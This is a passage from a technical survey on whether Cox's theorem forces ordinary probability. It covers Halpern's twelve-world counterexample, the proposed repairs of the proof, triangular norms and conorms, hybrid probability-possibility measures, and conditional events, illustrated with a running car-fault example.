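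This represents her opinion, but the set is not itself a quasi-measure, and the theorems apply only to its members. Division can then have more than one answer. In Halpern's lists for the two mechanics, the equation (0.2, 0) = (0.4, 0) ⊗ w can be solved with any second entry in w, because Ben gave the condition probability 0. If Ben instead used a cumulative measure and gave the condition a positive rank, his equation would have exactly one solution, and so would Ana's.

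## When do a sum and a product force ordinary probability?

Weydert's postulates fix the product almost completely but leave a choice of sums, so they allow ranks and pairs as well as probabilities. In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox argued that there is no such choice. He started from two main assumptions about degrees of belief, neither of which involves adding or multiplying, and concluded that the degrees must be probabilities, though perhaps on an unusual scale. Scientists still rely on his theorem. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), for example, calls the probability calculus the "only consistent extension of logic to partial truths".

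However, the usual proof has a gap. It applies an equation to all numbers in an interval, but the argument for that equation covers only numbers that are the plausibility of some event.

### Cox's two functions

Cox represents the plausibility of U given V, for any non-empty V, by a real number Pl(U|V). He assumes that two functions exist:

- Negation. Pl(not U|V) = S(Pl(U|V)).
- Conjunction. Pl(U and V|X) = F(Pl(U|V and X), Pl(V|X)), provided that "V and X" is not empty.

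F is the product ⊗ from Alg2. For probability, S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy.

F depends on only these two plausibilities, but the plausibility of "U and V" might depend on any of four numbers: the plausibilities of U and of V, each with or without the other as a condition. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, counts nine essentially different selections from these four and rules out five. One that he rules out uses only the plausibilities of U and V given X. Taking V to be U gives F(x, x) = x, and taking V to be "not U" gives F(x, S(x)) = ⊥. If U is exactly as plausible as its negation, then x = S(x), so x would have to be ⊥. Van Horn admits that he has no compelling argument against three of the remaining selections, but he prefers Cox's because it is simpler than those three, which all add further numbers to the two that Cox uses.

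Now take four nested events, with U₄ inside U₃, U₃ inside U₂ and U₂ inside U₁. Let x = Pl(U₄|U₃), y = Pl(U₃|U₂) and z = Pl(U₂|U₁). As with Friedman and Halpern's product, we get Pl(U₄|U₁) whether we combine x and y first or y and z first. This gives the associativity equation:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Cox solved this equation by assuming that F is twice differentiable. Later proofs use a theorem of the mathematician János Aczél. Suppose that F is continuous, that raising either argument always raises the result (unless the other argument is ⊥), and that the equation holds for all numbers in an interval. Then some continuous, strictly increasing function g satisfies g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). If we replace every plausibility x by w(x) = e^g(x), this becomes

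w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

On the new scale, F is multiplication. Certainty has the value 1 because combining it with x leaves x unchanged. Impossibility has the value 0.

The new numbers may still not be probabilities. Suppose a driver reports the square root of every probability. Her value for a flat battery is √0.1 ≈ 0.316, and her value for a failure given a flat battery is √0.9 ≈ 0.949. Their product is 0.3, or √0.09, which is her value for both happening, so her values already combine by ordinary multiplication. But her value for a sound battery is also 0.949, and adding that to her 0.316 for a flat one gives more than 1. To correct this, we have to square all her numbers. The function S determines the right power.

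### From negation to addition

Negating an event twice gives back the event, so S(S(x)) = x. If S is continuous and strictly decreasing, exactly one value satisfies S(x) = x. We raise all values to the power that turns this value into 1/2, which preserves multiplication. For the driver with the square roots, the value is 0.707 and the power is 2.

We get another equation for S by calculating the plausibility of "V but not U" in two ways. Let x be the plausibility of "U and V", and y the plausibility of V.

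1. Given V, U has plausibility x/y, so "not U" has S(x/y). The plausibility of "V but not U" is therefore y × S(x/y).
2. Let C be the event that U and V are not both true, which has plausibility S(x). "Not V" lies inside C and has plausibility S(y). Given C, "not V" therefore has S(y)/S(x), and V has S(S(y)/S(x)). Since "V and C" is the same event as "V but not U", its plausibility is S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

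So y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)). The logician Jeff Paris proved that if both equations hold throughout the interval, S(x) must be 1 − x. In the original car example, if V is a flat battery and U is a failure to start, then y = 0.1 and x = 0.09. The left side gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for "flat and starts", and the right side gives 0.91 × (0.01/0.91), which is also 0.01.

Addition now follows. If U and V are disjoint, "U or V" is the negation of "neither U nor V", so

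P(U or V) = 1 − P(not U) × (1 − P(V|not U)) = 1 − P(not U) + P(V) = P(U) + P(V).

Unlike Darwiche and Ginsberg, who started from a sum, Cox derives it from the product and a rule for negation.

### Reichenbach and Aczél start from the sum

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had a shorter proof, which assumes that the plausibilities of disjoint events add. Let A and B be disjoint events inside V, and let V lie inside X. Write x for Pl(A|V), y for Pl(B|V) and z for Pl(V|X). We can combine A and B before or after changing the condition from V to X, which gives

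F(x + y, z) = F(x, z) + F(y, z).

Setting x = 0 shows that F(0, z) = 0. For fixed z, increasing the first argument from x to x + y increases F by F(y, z), whatever the value of x. If F is differentiable, its graph for fixed z is therefore a straight line through 0, so F(x, z) = h(z) × x for some function h. Since certainty combined with z gives z, F(1, z) = z. Hence h(z) = z, and F(x, z) = xz.

Aczél's 1966 version assumes less about the sum and nothing about F. The sum can be any continuous function G that strictly increases in both arguments, but plausibilities must take every value in some interval.

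### Which assumptions exclude the rivals?

The minimum is continuous and associative, but it isn't strictly increasing, since raising 0.7 to 0.8 doesn't change min(0.7, 0.3). A three-valued scale shows why this matters. Suppose a person gives U the value 1 given V if V guarantees U, 0 if V rules U out, and 1/2 otherwise. This satisfies both of Cox's main assumptions, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = min(x, y). But if there are at least three worlds, relabeling the values can't turn them into probabilities, because some events require F(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2 and no probability strictly between 0 and 1 equals its own square. Dubois and Prade published an example with the same S and F in 1990.

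Van Horn agrees that the proof needs F to be strictly increasing. He thinks many people share the intuition behind this requirement, that "A and B" must become more plausible if B does and nothing else becomes less plausible, but he acknowledges that others don't.

Ranks and product-based possibilities pass this test, because on a suitable scale their product becomes ordinary multiplication, but they fail on negation. For the driver who uses ranks, "the battery is sound" and "it is not the case that the battery is flat and the car starts" both have rank 0, but their negations have ranks 1 and 2, so no function S can give both answers. Reichenbach's and Aczél's versions have no condition on negation, but they rule out ranks and product-based possibilities by requiring the sum to be strictly increasing. The sum of two ranks is their minimum, for example, and the minimum of 0 and 2 does not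 change if the 2 becomes a 1.

Partial orders fail for a different reason. The assumption that a plausibility is a single real number makes any two events comparable. This rules out Halpern's lists for the two mechanics, although their negation subtracts each entry from 1 and their product multiplies the entries. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, calls the assumption strong, and Van Horn considers it arguably the most fundamental difference between the Bayesian approach and its rivals.

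Glenn Shafer objected that a single number cannot express ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about life around the star Sirius might divide the possibilities into "life" and "no life" and give each 1/2. If they instead divide them into "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", equal shares give life only 1/3. Van Horn answers that the two divisions express different information, since the finer one includes the knowledge that life needs a planet. This removes the inconsistency but doesn't tell the person which number to use. Van Horn also defends single numbers on practical grounds, because they are simpler and let a person choose by maximising expected utility.

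### Twelve worlds and a small change

Halpern's counterexample grants Cox all of these assumptions. It has twelve worlds in four groups, with weights on widely separated scales:

| Group | Worlds | Weights | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | w₁, w₂, w₃ | 3, 2, 6 | 1 |
| Second | w₄, w₅, w₆ | 5, 6, 8 | 10⁴ |
| Third | w₇, w₈, w₉ | 3, 8, 8 | 10⁸ |
| Fourth | w₁₀, w₁₁, w₁₂ | 3, 2, 14 | 10¹⁸ |

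Conditional plausibilities are ordinary ratios of weights, except when the condition includes the whole fourth group. In that case, a tiny amount δ moves from w₁₀ to w₁₁, so their weights become 3 − δ and 2 + δ (times 10¹⁸). The plausibility of w₁₀ is then (3 − δ)/19 given the fourth group, but still 3/5 given only "w₁₀ or w₁₁".

Each group determines one value of F:

| Nested events | Value of F |
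|---|---|
| w₁, inside "w₁ or w₂", inside the first group | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| w₄, inside "w₄ or w₅", inside the second group | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| w₇, inside "w₇ or w₈", inside the third group | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| w₁₀, inside "w₁₀ or w₁₁", inside the fourth group | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives different results depending on which pair is combined first. Starting with the first two gives F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, while starting with the last two gives F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. So F is not associative. Since multiplication is associative, no one-to-one change of scale can turn F into multiplication.

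Yet the measure has everything else that Cox or Reichenbach required. Plausibilities of disjoint events add, S(x) = 1 − x, and Halpern shows that F can be commutative, infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing except where an argument is 0. He chooses δ so small that it never reverses a strict comparison. The scales are so far apart that, when a condition includes worlds from several groups, conditional plausibilities differ by less than 0.002 from those within the heaviest group alone.

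Cox's derivation of associativity needs four nested events whose successive conditional plausibilities are 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. The first group provides 3/5 and 5/11, and the second provides 5/11 and 11/19, but no chain of events provides all three. The derivation therefore establishes associativity only for values that occur together in such a chain, which is the limited form that Friedman and Halpern proved for plausibility measures. Reichenbach's equation has the same limit, because his slope argument lets x and y vary continuously, while twelve worlds yield only finitely many values.

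The example offers little as an alternative to probability, because its values never differ from those of an ordinary probability measure by more than δ. Halpern conjectures that every function satisfying Cox's assumptions is close, in some sense, to a rescaled probability. However, the example does refute the claim that these assumptions allow only one calculus.

### Did Cox see the problem?

Halpern published a conference version of the counterexample in 1996. Snow replied in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* (1998) that Cox had made an assumption that rules out the counterexample. In *Cox's Theorem*, a short online post, Snow wrote that the assumption appears on page 6 of the 1946 paper, immediately after the associativity equation. Cox asks there that the equation hold for all values of x, y and z.

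Halpern conceded that he had been wrong to say Cox overlooked the issue, but thought the correction made the theorem less convincing. If F is associative everywhere and has continuous second derivatives, it is already multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief. The assumption therefore contains much of the conclusion. The proof also needs the two equations for S to hold throughout the interval. Halpern notes that hardly anyone discusses the longer one, y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)), and he doubts that anybody would find it natural on its own. In a 1978 paper, Cox avoided it by assuming S(x) = 1 − x.

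With all these assumptions the theorem is correct, even for finitely many worlds. But it requires the equations to hold even for values that no event has, and the only apparent reason for this is that they hold for values that events do have. Someone with one finite problem can reject this extension without contradicting any of their own judgments.

### Filling the gaps between values

Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 that added a density condition. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be four nested events whose successive conditional plausibilities come as close to those numbers as we like. Since F is continuous, an equation that holds on this dense set of values holds for all values between 0 and 1.

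No finite set of worlds can satisfy the density condition, so it excludes some of the simplest uses of probability. A single fair die, for example, produces only thirteen different conditional probabilities, and none between 0 and 1/6. *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) raises the same objection about tossing a coin.

Halpern considers two ways to meet this requirement. One is to enlarge the set of worlds with irrelevant events, such as an unlimited series of fair coin tosses, as Leonard Savage did in his theory of decision. The other is to consider many finite problems together and require the same F and S in all of them, so that four nested events with nearly the right values need to exist only in some problem, not in every one.

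Adding coin tosses doesn't by itself produce a dense set of values. A person who uses ranks would give rank 0 to heads, to tails, and to ten heads in a row. The extension works only if the person also makes fine distinctions among series of tosses. Halpern objects that this requires the person to have opinions about events they were never interested in.

Van Horn defends the requirement that one set of rules cover all problems. He argues that people would have made little progress in mathematics if every new domain had needed new rules of logic. He also denies that a finite set of propositions leads to a finite set of plausibilities, because the same proposition can have different plausibilities given different information. For example, if we know only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle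 gets taller relative to its width. Snow similarly argues that a believer can adopt an objective probability of any precision, such as the probability that an atom decays within an hour, without having to feel the difference between one degree of belief and the next.

This is a good answer to Halpern's twelve worlds, since nobody would choose that F as a general rule for reasoning. But a general rule does not need a dense scale. Ranks, for example, use the same minimum and addition in every problem, and their values are whole numbers. Van Horn says that Halpern gives no reason for wanting only finitely many degrees. One possible reason is that an expert may have no numbers to offer, as was the case with Darwiche's medical expert.

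### One more distinction

Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, replace density with a condition they call refinability. For any plausibility that occurs in a model and any event that isn't impossible, we must be able to introduce a new event that has that plausibility given the existing one. Adding the new event must not change the plausibilities already in the model. We must also be able to make two such new events independent of each other.

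Halpern's example fails this test after a single refinement. The value 3/5 occurs in the example, so we should be able to split w₄ into two parts and give one part plausibility 3/5 given w₄. We then need to find that part's plausibility given the second group.

- Given the second group, w₄ has plausibility 5/19, so the answer is F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.
- Given "w₄ or w₅", the part has plausibility F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11. That event has plausibility 11/19 given the second group, so the answer is F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.

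The new part completes the missing chain, and the two answers conflict. Arnborg and Sjödin report that if a model has finitely many plausibility values, then refinability, strictly increasing operations and a total order together force those values to be ordinary probabilities, up to a change of scale.

Refinability seems the hardest of the repairs for a finite reasoner to refuse. People constantly notice new distinctions, and a driver might well ask whether the flat battery is an old one. If her existing judgments left no consistent way to answer, something would be wrong with them. She could still reply that she would revise F or her earlier values if that happened. Refinability also doesn't rule out the three-degree scale, which can accommodate any number of new distinctions. Arnborg and Sjödin exclude that scale separately by requiring the sum and product to be strictly increasing.

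Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, use repetition instead. They argue that if a person can reason about one roll of a die, the same system should work for two rolls. The plausibility of A on one roll and B on the other must be the product, under F, of their separate plausibilities. Events from different repetitions can then form the chain that Halpern's example lacks. The original problem can remain finite, but the proof needs unlimited imagined repetitions.

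Terenin and Draper say they prove that F is strictly increasing rather than assume it. The proof depends on how we read their continuity axiom, by which the plausibilities of a growing sequence of events rise to the plausibility of their union. If "rise" allows a value to stay the same for a while, the scale with three degrees satisfies all five of their axioms on a finite set of worlds. The minimum also handles repetitions correctly, since it makes a pair of results certain if both are certain, impossible if either is impossible, and 1/2 otherwise. We can exclude this scale by requiring a larger event to always be strictly more plausible. But then no possible event can have probability 0, which rules out the uniform distribution on an interval that Terenin and Draper use to show that their axioms are consistent.

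### Building strictness or units into the axioms

Knuth and Skilling (2010), in *Foundations of Inference*, do not rely on negation, continuity or differentiability. Their main axioms for the sum are that larger events have larger values, that adding the same disjoint event to two others preserves a strict comparison, and that the sum is associative. The sum is then ordinary addition on a suitable scale, and a similar argument about chains of events yields multiplication.

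They work only with finite sets, but of any size, and they require the equations to hold for arbitrary values. So they assume, like Cox, that one sum serves every possible assignment of values. The six-world measure shows that, without this assumption, a sum can be strictly increasing and still depend on how its terms are grouped. No one-to-one change of scale turns such a sum into ordinary addition. Ranks fail for a simpler reason: "the car fails" has the same rank as the smaller event "the battery is flat and the car fails".

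The shortest repair comes from Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem*. They argue that plausibility is like a position on a line between "false" and "true", and that the choice of units should make no difference. Multiplying the first argument of F by a constant should therefore multiply the result by the same constant. Then

F(x, y) = x × F(1, y) = xy.

This needs neither continuity nor associativity. In Halpern's example, F(3/5, 5/19) would have to equal 3/5 × 5/19 = 3/19, but it does not, so his F violates the axiom.

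This short argument relies on a strong axiom, which treats plausibilities as quantities measured in units. Benferhat and Kreinovich's argument for min-based conditioning instead requires the method to stay the same under every change of scale that preserves order. Accepting Dupré and Tipler's axiom means taking ratios of plausibilities to be meaningful, so someone who uses numbers only to label an order has no reason to accept it. The axiom works just as well for twelve worlds as for infinitely many, so someone reasoning about finitely many worlds who does measure plausibility this way has no reason to reject the conclusion about F.

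### Infinitesimals and incomparable events

The theorem changes if plausibilities need not be real numbers. Arnborg and Sjödin report that some infinite models are refinable but cannot be rescaled to ordinary probabilities. They accept infinitesimal probabilities, as Weydert did, rather than add an assumption to exclude such models. They prove that the plausibilities fit into an ordered field if the operations are also defined for all the values that refinement can require. An ordered field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. The real numbers are one such field, but others contain infinitesimals.

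To exclude infinitesimals, other theorists assume either that plausibilities are real numbers or that the sum of enough copies of any positive value exceeds any given limit on the scale. Arnborg and Sjödin find neither assumption very compelling, except the restriction to real numbers when people make decisions strictly by expected utility. In that case, infinitely small differences have no practical effect.

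For partially ordered plausibilities, they first assumed that one event is more plausible than another if it is so under each of several totally ordered measures. Their 2015 revision adds an informal proof of this for any refinable calculus that fits into a partially ordered ring, where one can add, subtract and multiply but not always divide. So a person who gives up comparability but keeps the rest of the algebra ends up with a set of probability distributions, possibly with infinitesimals, instead of a single distribution. This set is much like Halpern's lists.

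### How much does a finite reasoner have to accept?

Most of the repairs address only the small gap between Halpern's F and multiplication. They don't decide between probability and its alternatives (ranks, possibilities or lists), because the assumptions about real numbers, negation and strictly increasing operations already exclude those alternatives. For example, a driver who thinks twenty remote faults are no more plausible than one has rejected the strictly increasing sum, and a denser set of events gives her no reason to accept it.

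*Not Bayes* claims more generally that Cox's argument and others like it are circular because their assumptions already contain the rules of probability. This criticism seems fair if an author assumes that F is associative everywhere or that S(x) = 1 − x. It seems less fair to refinability, which restricts how a model can grow and does not involve multiplication. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), another attempt to avoid Cox's assumptions, derives probabilities for finite problems directly. It matches plausibilities with rational numbers between 0 and 1, so they need not fill a continuous interval.

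Even a person who accepts every assumption learns only that some probability measure fits their plausibilities. Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, points out that such a measure may not be useful for any particular task in automated reasoning. For the driver, the theorem does not determine whether P(f|not b) is 0.01 or 0.02.

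## Which other sums and products fit on the scale from 0 to 1?

Suppose plausibilities are numbers from 0 to 1, as in probability, and both operations are continuous. If the product must also distribute over the sum, as far as a scale that stops at 1 allows, only three kinds of system are possible: probability, possibly on a stretched scale; possibility; and hybrids that treat implausible events as possibility theory does and plausible ones as probability theory does.

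### Triangular norms and conorms

The standard candidate for a product on this scale is a triangular norm, or t-norm. It is a commutative and associative operation that combines two numbers from 0 to 1 into a third number in that range. Raising either number never lowers the result, and combining x with 1 gives x. The corresponding candidate for a sum is a triangular conorm, or t-conorm, which meets the same conditions except that combining x with 0, instead of 1, gives x.

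Klement, Mesiar and Pap (2004), in *Triangular norms. Position paper I*, trace the name to Karl Menger, who studied spaces in which the distance between two points is a probability distribution instead of a number. He needed an operation like this to restate the triangle inequality. Three t-norms and three t-conorms come up most often:

| t-norm x ⊗ y | 0.7 ⊗ 0.6 | t-conorm x ⊕ y | 0.7 ⊕ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
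| Minimum: min(x, y) | 0.6 | Maximum: max(x, y) | 0.7 |
| Multiplication: xy | 0.42 | Probabilistic sum: x + y − xy | 0.88 |
| Łukasiewicz: max(x + y − 1, 0) | 0.3 | Bounded sum: min(x + y, 1) | 1 |

The two operations in each row are duals, which means that x ⊕ y = 1 − (1 − x) ⊗ (1 − y). But duals are not always the right pair for representing uncertainty. For example, probability theory combines multiplication with the bounded sum rather than with multiplication's dual, the probabilistic sum.

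### Measures built on a conorm

Dubois and Prade (1982), in *On Several Representations of an Uncertain Body of Evidence*, argued that if a measure on this scale has a sum, the structure of events makes that sum a t-conorm. But as we saw with the six-world measure, that structure guarantees associativity only for values of disjoint events. Weber (1984), in *⊥-decomposable measures and integrals for Archimedean t-conorms ⊥*, developed a theory of integration for these measures. Weber's ⊥ denotes the t-conorm, not the least plausibility.

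If there are finitely many worlds, their values determine the value of every event, and together they must combine to 1. What this requires depends on the conorm:

- With the maximum, some world must have the value 1. These are the possibility measures.
- With the bounded sum, the values must total at least 1. If they total exactly 1, we have a probability measure. But a flat battery with the value 0.7 and an empty tank with the value 0.6 are also allowed.
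- With the probabilistic sum, an event or its complement must have the value 1, because x + y − xy = 1 means that (1 − x)(1 − y) = 0.

### When is a sum just addition on another scale?

Michio Sugeno's measures use the sum x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y + λxy), where λ is a fixed number greater than −1. Let λ be 3, and suppose a car has two possible faults, each with the value 1/3. Then 1/3 ⊕ 1/3 = 1/3 + 1/3 + 3 × 1/9 = 1. The function s(x) = log₄(1 + 3x) converts this sum into the ordinary addition used in probability. It turns each 1/3 into 1/2, and the two halves add up to 1. This works because 1 + 3(x ⊕ y) = (1 + 3x)(1 + 3y) whenever x + y + 3xy is at most 1, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

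A function like s is an additive generator. It is continuous and strictly increasing, with s(0) = 0, and it satisfies

x ⊕ y = s⁻¹(min(s(x) + s(y), s(1))).

A continuous t-conorm has an additive generator exactly when x ⊕ x is greater than x for every x strictly between 0 and 1. The maximum has no additive generator because max(x, x) = x. If it had a generator s, then s(x) would have to equal either 2s(x) or the cap s(1), but s(x) lies strictly between 0 and s(1).

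If s(1) is finite, we call the conorm nilpotent, and we can rescale s so that s(1) = 1. Applying s to the plausibilities then gives a probability measure, provided that no sum had to be capped. Cavallo, D'Apuzzo and Squillante (2009), in *Independence and convergence in non-additive settings*, omit this condition when they state that an event's value determines its complement's value. The battery and tank, with values 0.7 and 0.6, are a counterexample, because the paper's rule would give the tank 0.3.

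If s(1) is infinite, the conorm is strict, as with the probabilistic sum, where s(x) = −ln(1 − x). Under a strict conorm, values below 1 never add up to 1, however many we combine, so no rescaling gives a probability measure.

### Which products distribute over which sums?

We saw that ordinary multiplication does not distribute over capped addition for all values. Among t-conorms, only the maximum allows a t-norm to distribute over it everywhere. To see why, let both terms of the sum be 1:

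x = x ⊗ 1 = x ⊗ (1 ⊕ 1) = x ⊕ x.

So the sum is idempotent, and the maximum is the only idempotent t-conorm.

Halpern avoided this problem by restricting distributivity to meaningful combinations. Klement, Mesiar and Pap use a simpler restriction in their book *Triangular Norms* (2000), requiring x ⊗ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z) only when y ⊕ z is less than 1. Their theorem, which Pap (2009), in *Decision Making by Hybrid Probabilistic-Possibilistic Utility Theory*, restates, describes every solution. A continuous t-norm distributes in this sense over a continuous t-conorm exactly when there is a threshold t, from 0 to 1, such that:

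- For x and y from t to 1, s(x ⊕ y) = min(s(x) + s(y), 1) and s(x ⊗ y) = s(x) × s(y), where s is a continuous, strictly increasing function with s(t) = 0 and s(1) = 1.
- For x and y from 0 to t, ⊕ is the maximum, and ⊗ is any continuous t-norm shrunk to fit this interval.
- If one value is below t and the other above it, ⊕ is the maximum and ⊗ is the minimum.

The possibility-like part lies below the threshold for a simple reason. Suppose y is less than 1 and y ⊕ y = y. For any x, distributivity gives

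x ⊗ y = x ⊗ (y ⊕ y) = (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ y),

so x ⊗ y is idempotent too. As x rises from 0 to 1, x ⊗ y passes through every value from 0 to y, because ⊗ is continuous. Every value below an idempotent value is therefore idempotent, and the sum is the maximum up to some threshold.

Above the threshold, the sum has a generator. This generator cannot be strict. If it were, y ⊕ z would be less than 1 for all y and z below 1, so by continuity distributivity would also hold for 1 ⊕ 1, and the sum would be the maximum everywhere. The product must be multiplication on the scale of s, for the same reason as in Reichenbach's proof.

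If t = 0, the whole scale is probability, possibly stretched. The stretch determines the product as well as the sum. With Sugeno's sum and λ = 3, 1/3 corresponds to the probability 1/2, so the product of 1/3 and 1/3 corresponds to 1/4 and is about 0.138, not 1/9. If we instead define Pl(U|V) as Pl(U and V)/Pl(V), the sum depends on the condition. It becomes x + y + 3Pl(V)xy for values that need no capping, so no single function can satisfy Alg1. Weber also gets sums that depend on the condition in *Conditional measures and their applications to fuzzy sets*, where he builds conditional measures from a conorm and a separately chosen product.

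If t = 1, the sum is the maximum and the product can be any continuous t-norm, including both of the usual products for possibility. Not all of these t-norms are equally suitable for conditioning. Under the Łukasiewicz product, if V has possibility 0.6, the possibility x of "not V" given V must satisfy max(x + 0.6 − 1, 0) = 0, which holds for any x from 0 to 0.4. Taking the largest solution, as min-based conditioning does, leaves "not V" with possibility 0.4 after we learn V. *Conditional Independence in Possibility Theory* (2013) recommends the minimum or a product like multiplication to anyone who finds this unacceptable. One could also set x to 0. We then get the other conditional values by adding 0.4 to the possibility of "U and V". This is the same as subtracting ranks if we treat 1 minus the possibility as a rank.

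### A hybrid with numbers

A threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives a hybrid. Dubois, Pap and Prade, in *Hybrid probabilistic-possibilistic mixtures and utility functions*, used such operations to generalise the mixing of probabilities. In the simplest version, if x and y are both greater than t,

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y − t) and x ⊗ y = t + (x − t)(y − t)/(1 − t).

For all other pairs, the sum is the maximum and the product is the minimum.

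*Eliciting hybrid probability-possibility functions and their decision evaluation models* (Dubois, Guillaume and Rico, 2023) gives an example with t = 0.5 and three states, which we can take as possible causes of the car's failure. It also shows that each value in a hybrid is a weighted average of a possibility and a probability, with weights t and 1 − t. Only causes with possibility 1 can have a positive probability.

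| Cause | Possibility | Probability | Hybrid value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Empty tank | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Broken starter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

"Battery or tank" has the value 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 1. "Tank or starter" has the value max(0.7, 0.2) = 0.7, the same as "tank" alone.

Now suppose that, given a flat battery, a warning light has the value 0.9 for being on and 0.6 for being off. These two values combine to 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1. The products are

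0.9 ⊗ 0.8 = 0.5 + (0.4 × 0.3)/0.5 = 0.74 and 0.6 ⊗ 0.8 = 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.3)/0.5 = 0.56,

and their sum is 0.74 + 0.56 − 0.5 = 0.8, the value of the flat battery. The probabilities underneath behave as usual. The light is on with probability 0.8 given a flat battery, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 is the probability behind the value 0.74.

In *Sequential Decision-Making Under Uncertainty Using Hybrid Probability-Possibility Functions*, Dubois, Fargier and colleagues (2021) suggest that the threshold t could be the probability a person reserves for the actual state being one that nobody has observed. The person gives ordinary probabilities to the normal states but only degrees of possibility to the unobserved ones. The hybrid values are also upper probabilities. In the example, the probability of a flat battery can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, an empty tank from 0.2 to 0.7, and a broken starter from 0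 to 0.2. The upper probabilities of two disjoint events don't generally determine the upper probability of their union, but they do when they have this form.

The threshold can also preserve a distinction that normalising would erase. Weights of 0.6 and 0.6 for two causes fit a hybrid with t = 0.2, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are ordinary probabilities. Rescaling the first pair to total 1 would make the two cases identical.

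These measures violate Cox's condition on negation, which requires the value of an event to determine the value of its complement. For example, "battery or tank" and the set of all worlds both have value 1, but their complements have values 0.2 and 0. Pap remarks that the measures satisfy Cox's conditions except the requirement that the product be strictly increasing, but the condition on negation is also an exception.

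### Ties on both sides of the threshold

The three-cause example satisfies all of Halpern's algebraic conditions if we choose suitable conditional values. No choice works if we give the battery and the tank the value 0.75 each and add a faulty immobiliser with the value 0.2, the same as the starter.

1. "Starter or immobiliser" has the value max(0.2, 0.2) = 0.2. This is not ⊥, so by Acc4 we can condition on it.
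2. Let x be the value of the starter given this event. By Alg2, x ⊗ 0.2 = 0.2. But 1 ⊗ 0.2 is also 0.2, so Alg4 gives x = 1. The same argument gives the immobiliser the value 1.
3. By Alg1, 1 ⊕ 1 = 1, and this combination is now meaningful.
4. By Alg3, 0.75 = 0.75 ⊗ (1 ⊕ 1) = 0.75 ⊕ 0.75. But "battery or tank" has the value 1.

The argument does not use the formula for ⊗, so a different product would not help. In any algebraic measure, if two disjoint events have the same plausibility, other than ⊥, and are together no more plausible than either alone, then the same is true of every pair of equally plausible disjoint events. Weydert's postulates exclude hybrids for a similar reason. His own pairs of a rank and a real number avoid the conflict because two equally implausible faults are together more plausible than either alone.

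Pap's equations for splitting a choice among three outcomes into two successive choices have the same difficulty. He requires the conditional values to combine to exactly 1 without capping and says that the solution is always unique, but his case analysis assumes that the two values being separated differ. For the starter and the immobiliser, the equations allow conditional values of either 0.75 and 0.75 or 1 and 0.3.

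Dubois, Pap and Prade seem to claim too much when they conclude that any practically useful theory of this kind must use one of the pairs of operations in the theorem. The theorem assumes that the operations are continuous and distribute across the whole scale, but a person with finitely many events needs them only for the values that occur. The ties also show that even a pair from the theorem may not give conditional values that satisfy Alg1 to Alg4.

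### Conditional events with a third value

In *From Conditional Events to Conditional Measures* (2001), Giulianella Coletti and Romano Scozzafava derive rules for conditional plausibility from the logic of conditional statements. On a view that goes back to de Finetti, "U given V" is true if U and V both hold, false if V holds without U, and undetermined if V does not hold. Coletti and Scozzafava replace the single value "undetermined" with one that depends on U and V, and treat this third value as the conditional plausibility Pl(U|V).

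With 1 for true and 0 for false, we can see how operations on conditional statements lead to rules for plausibilities:

- Let U and U′ be disjoint, and add "U given V" to "U′ given V". If V holds, the result is 1 when U or U′ holds and 0 otherwise. If V does not hold, it is Pl(U|V) ⊕ Pl(U′|V). For the result to be the statement "U or U′, given V", this last value must be Pl(U or U′|V), which is Alg1.
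- Multiply "U given V and V′" by "V given V′". If V′ holds, the result is 1 when U and V both hold and 0 otherwise. If V′ does not hold, it is Pl(U|V and V′) ⊗ Pl(V|V′). For the result to be "U and V, given V′", this must equal Pl(U and V|V′), which is Alg2.

Halpern's CPl4 also follows, because "U given V" and "U and V, given V" are true in the same worlds and false in the same worlds. Conditional plausibility is basic, as in Popper's approach.

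These two rules also imply part of distributivity. If a₁ and a₂ are the plausibilities of disjoint events given V, and b is the plausibility of V, then (a₁ ⊕ a₂) ⊗ b = (a₁ ⊗ b) ⊕ (a₂ ⊗ b), since both sides give the plausibility of the same event. Alg3 puts the sum in the other factor, and it also applies when the values come from unrelated events.

The derivation does not yield cancellation, which allows more conditional measures, including the hybrid with ties. Given that either the starter or the immobiliser is to blame, we can assign each the value 0.75, because 0.75 ⊗ 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.75 ⊕ 0.75 = 1. But the earlier values no longer determine the conditional ones, since 1 and 0.3 would fit equally well. The driver has to choose, as she does when a condition has probability 0. Likewise, if the product is the minimum, min-based conditioning is only one of many rules that satisfy Alg2.

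Coletti and Scozzafava's *A Short Account of Decomposable Measures of Uncertainty* (2002) applies their framework to ranking functions and possibility measures as well as probability. Coletti's *Toward a general theory of conditional beliefs* (2006) describes a wider class of generalised decomposable measures, in which probabilities are the most specific and belief functions the most general. Alg1 excludes belief functions, so the rule of combination for this class must be weaker.

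## Do independence and Bayesian networks carry over?

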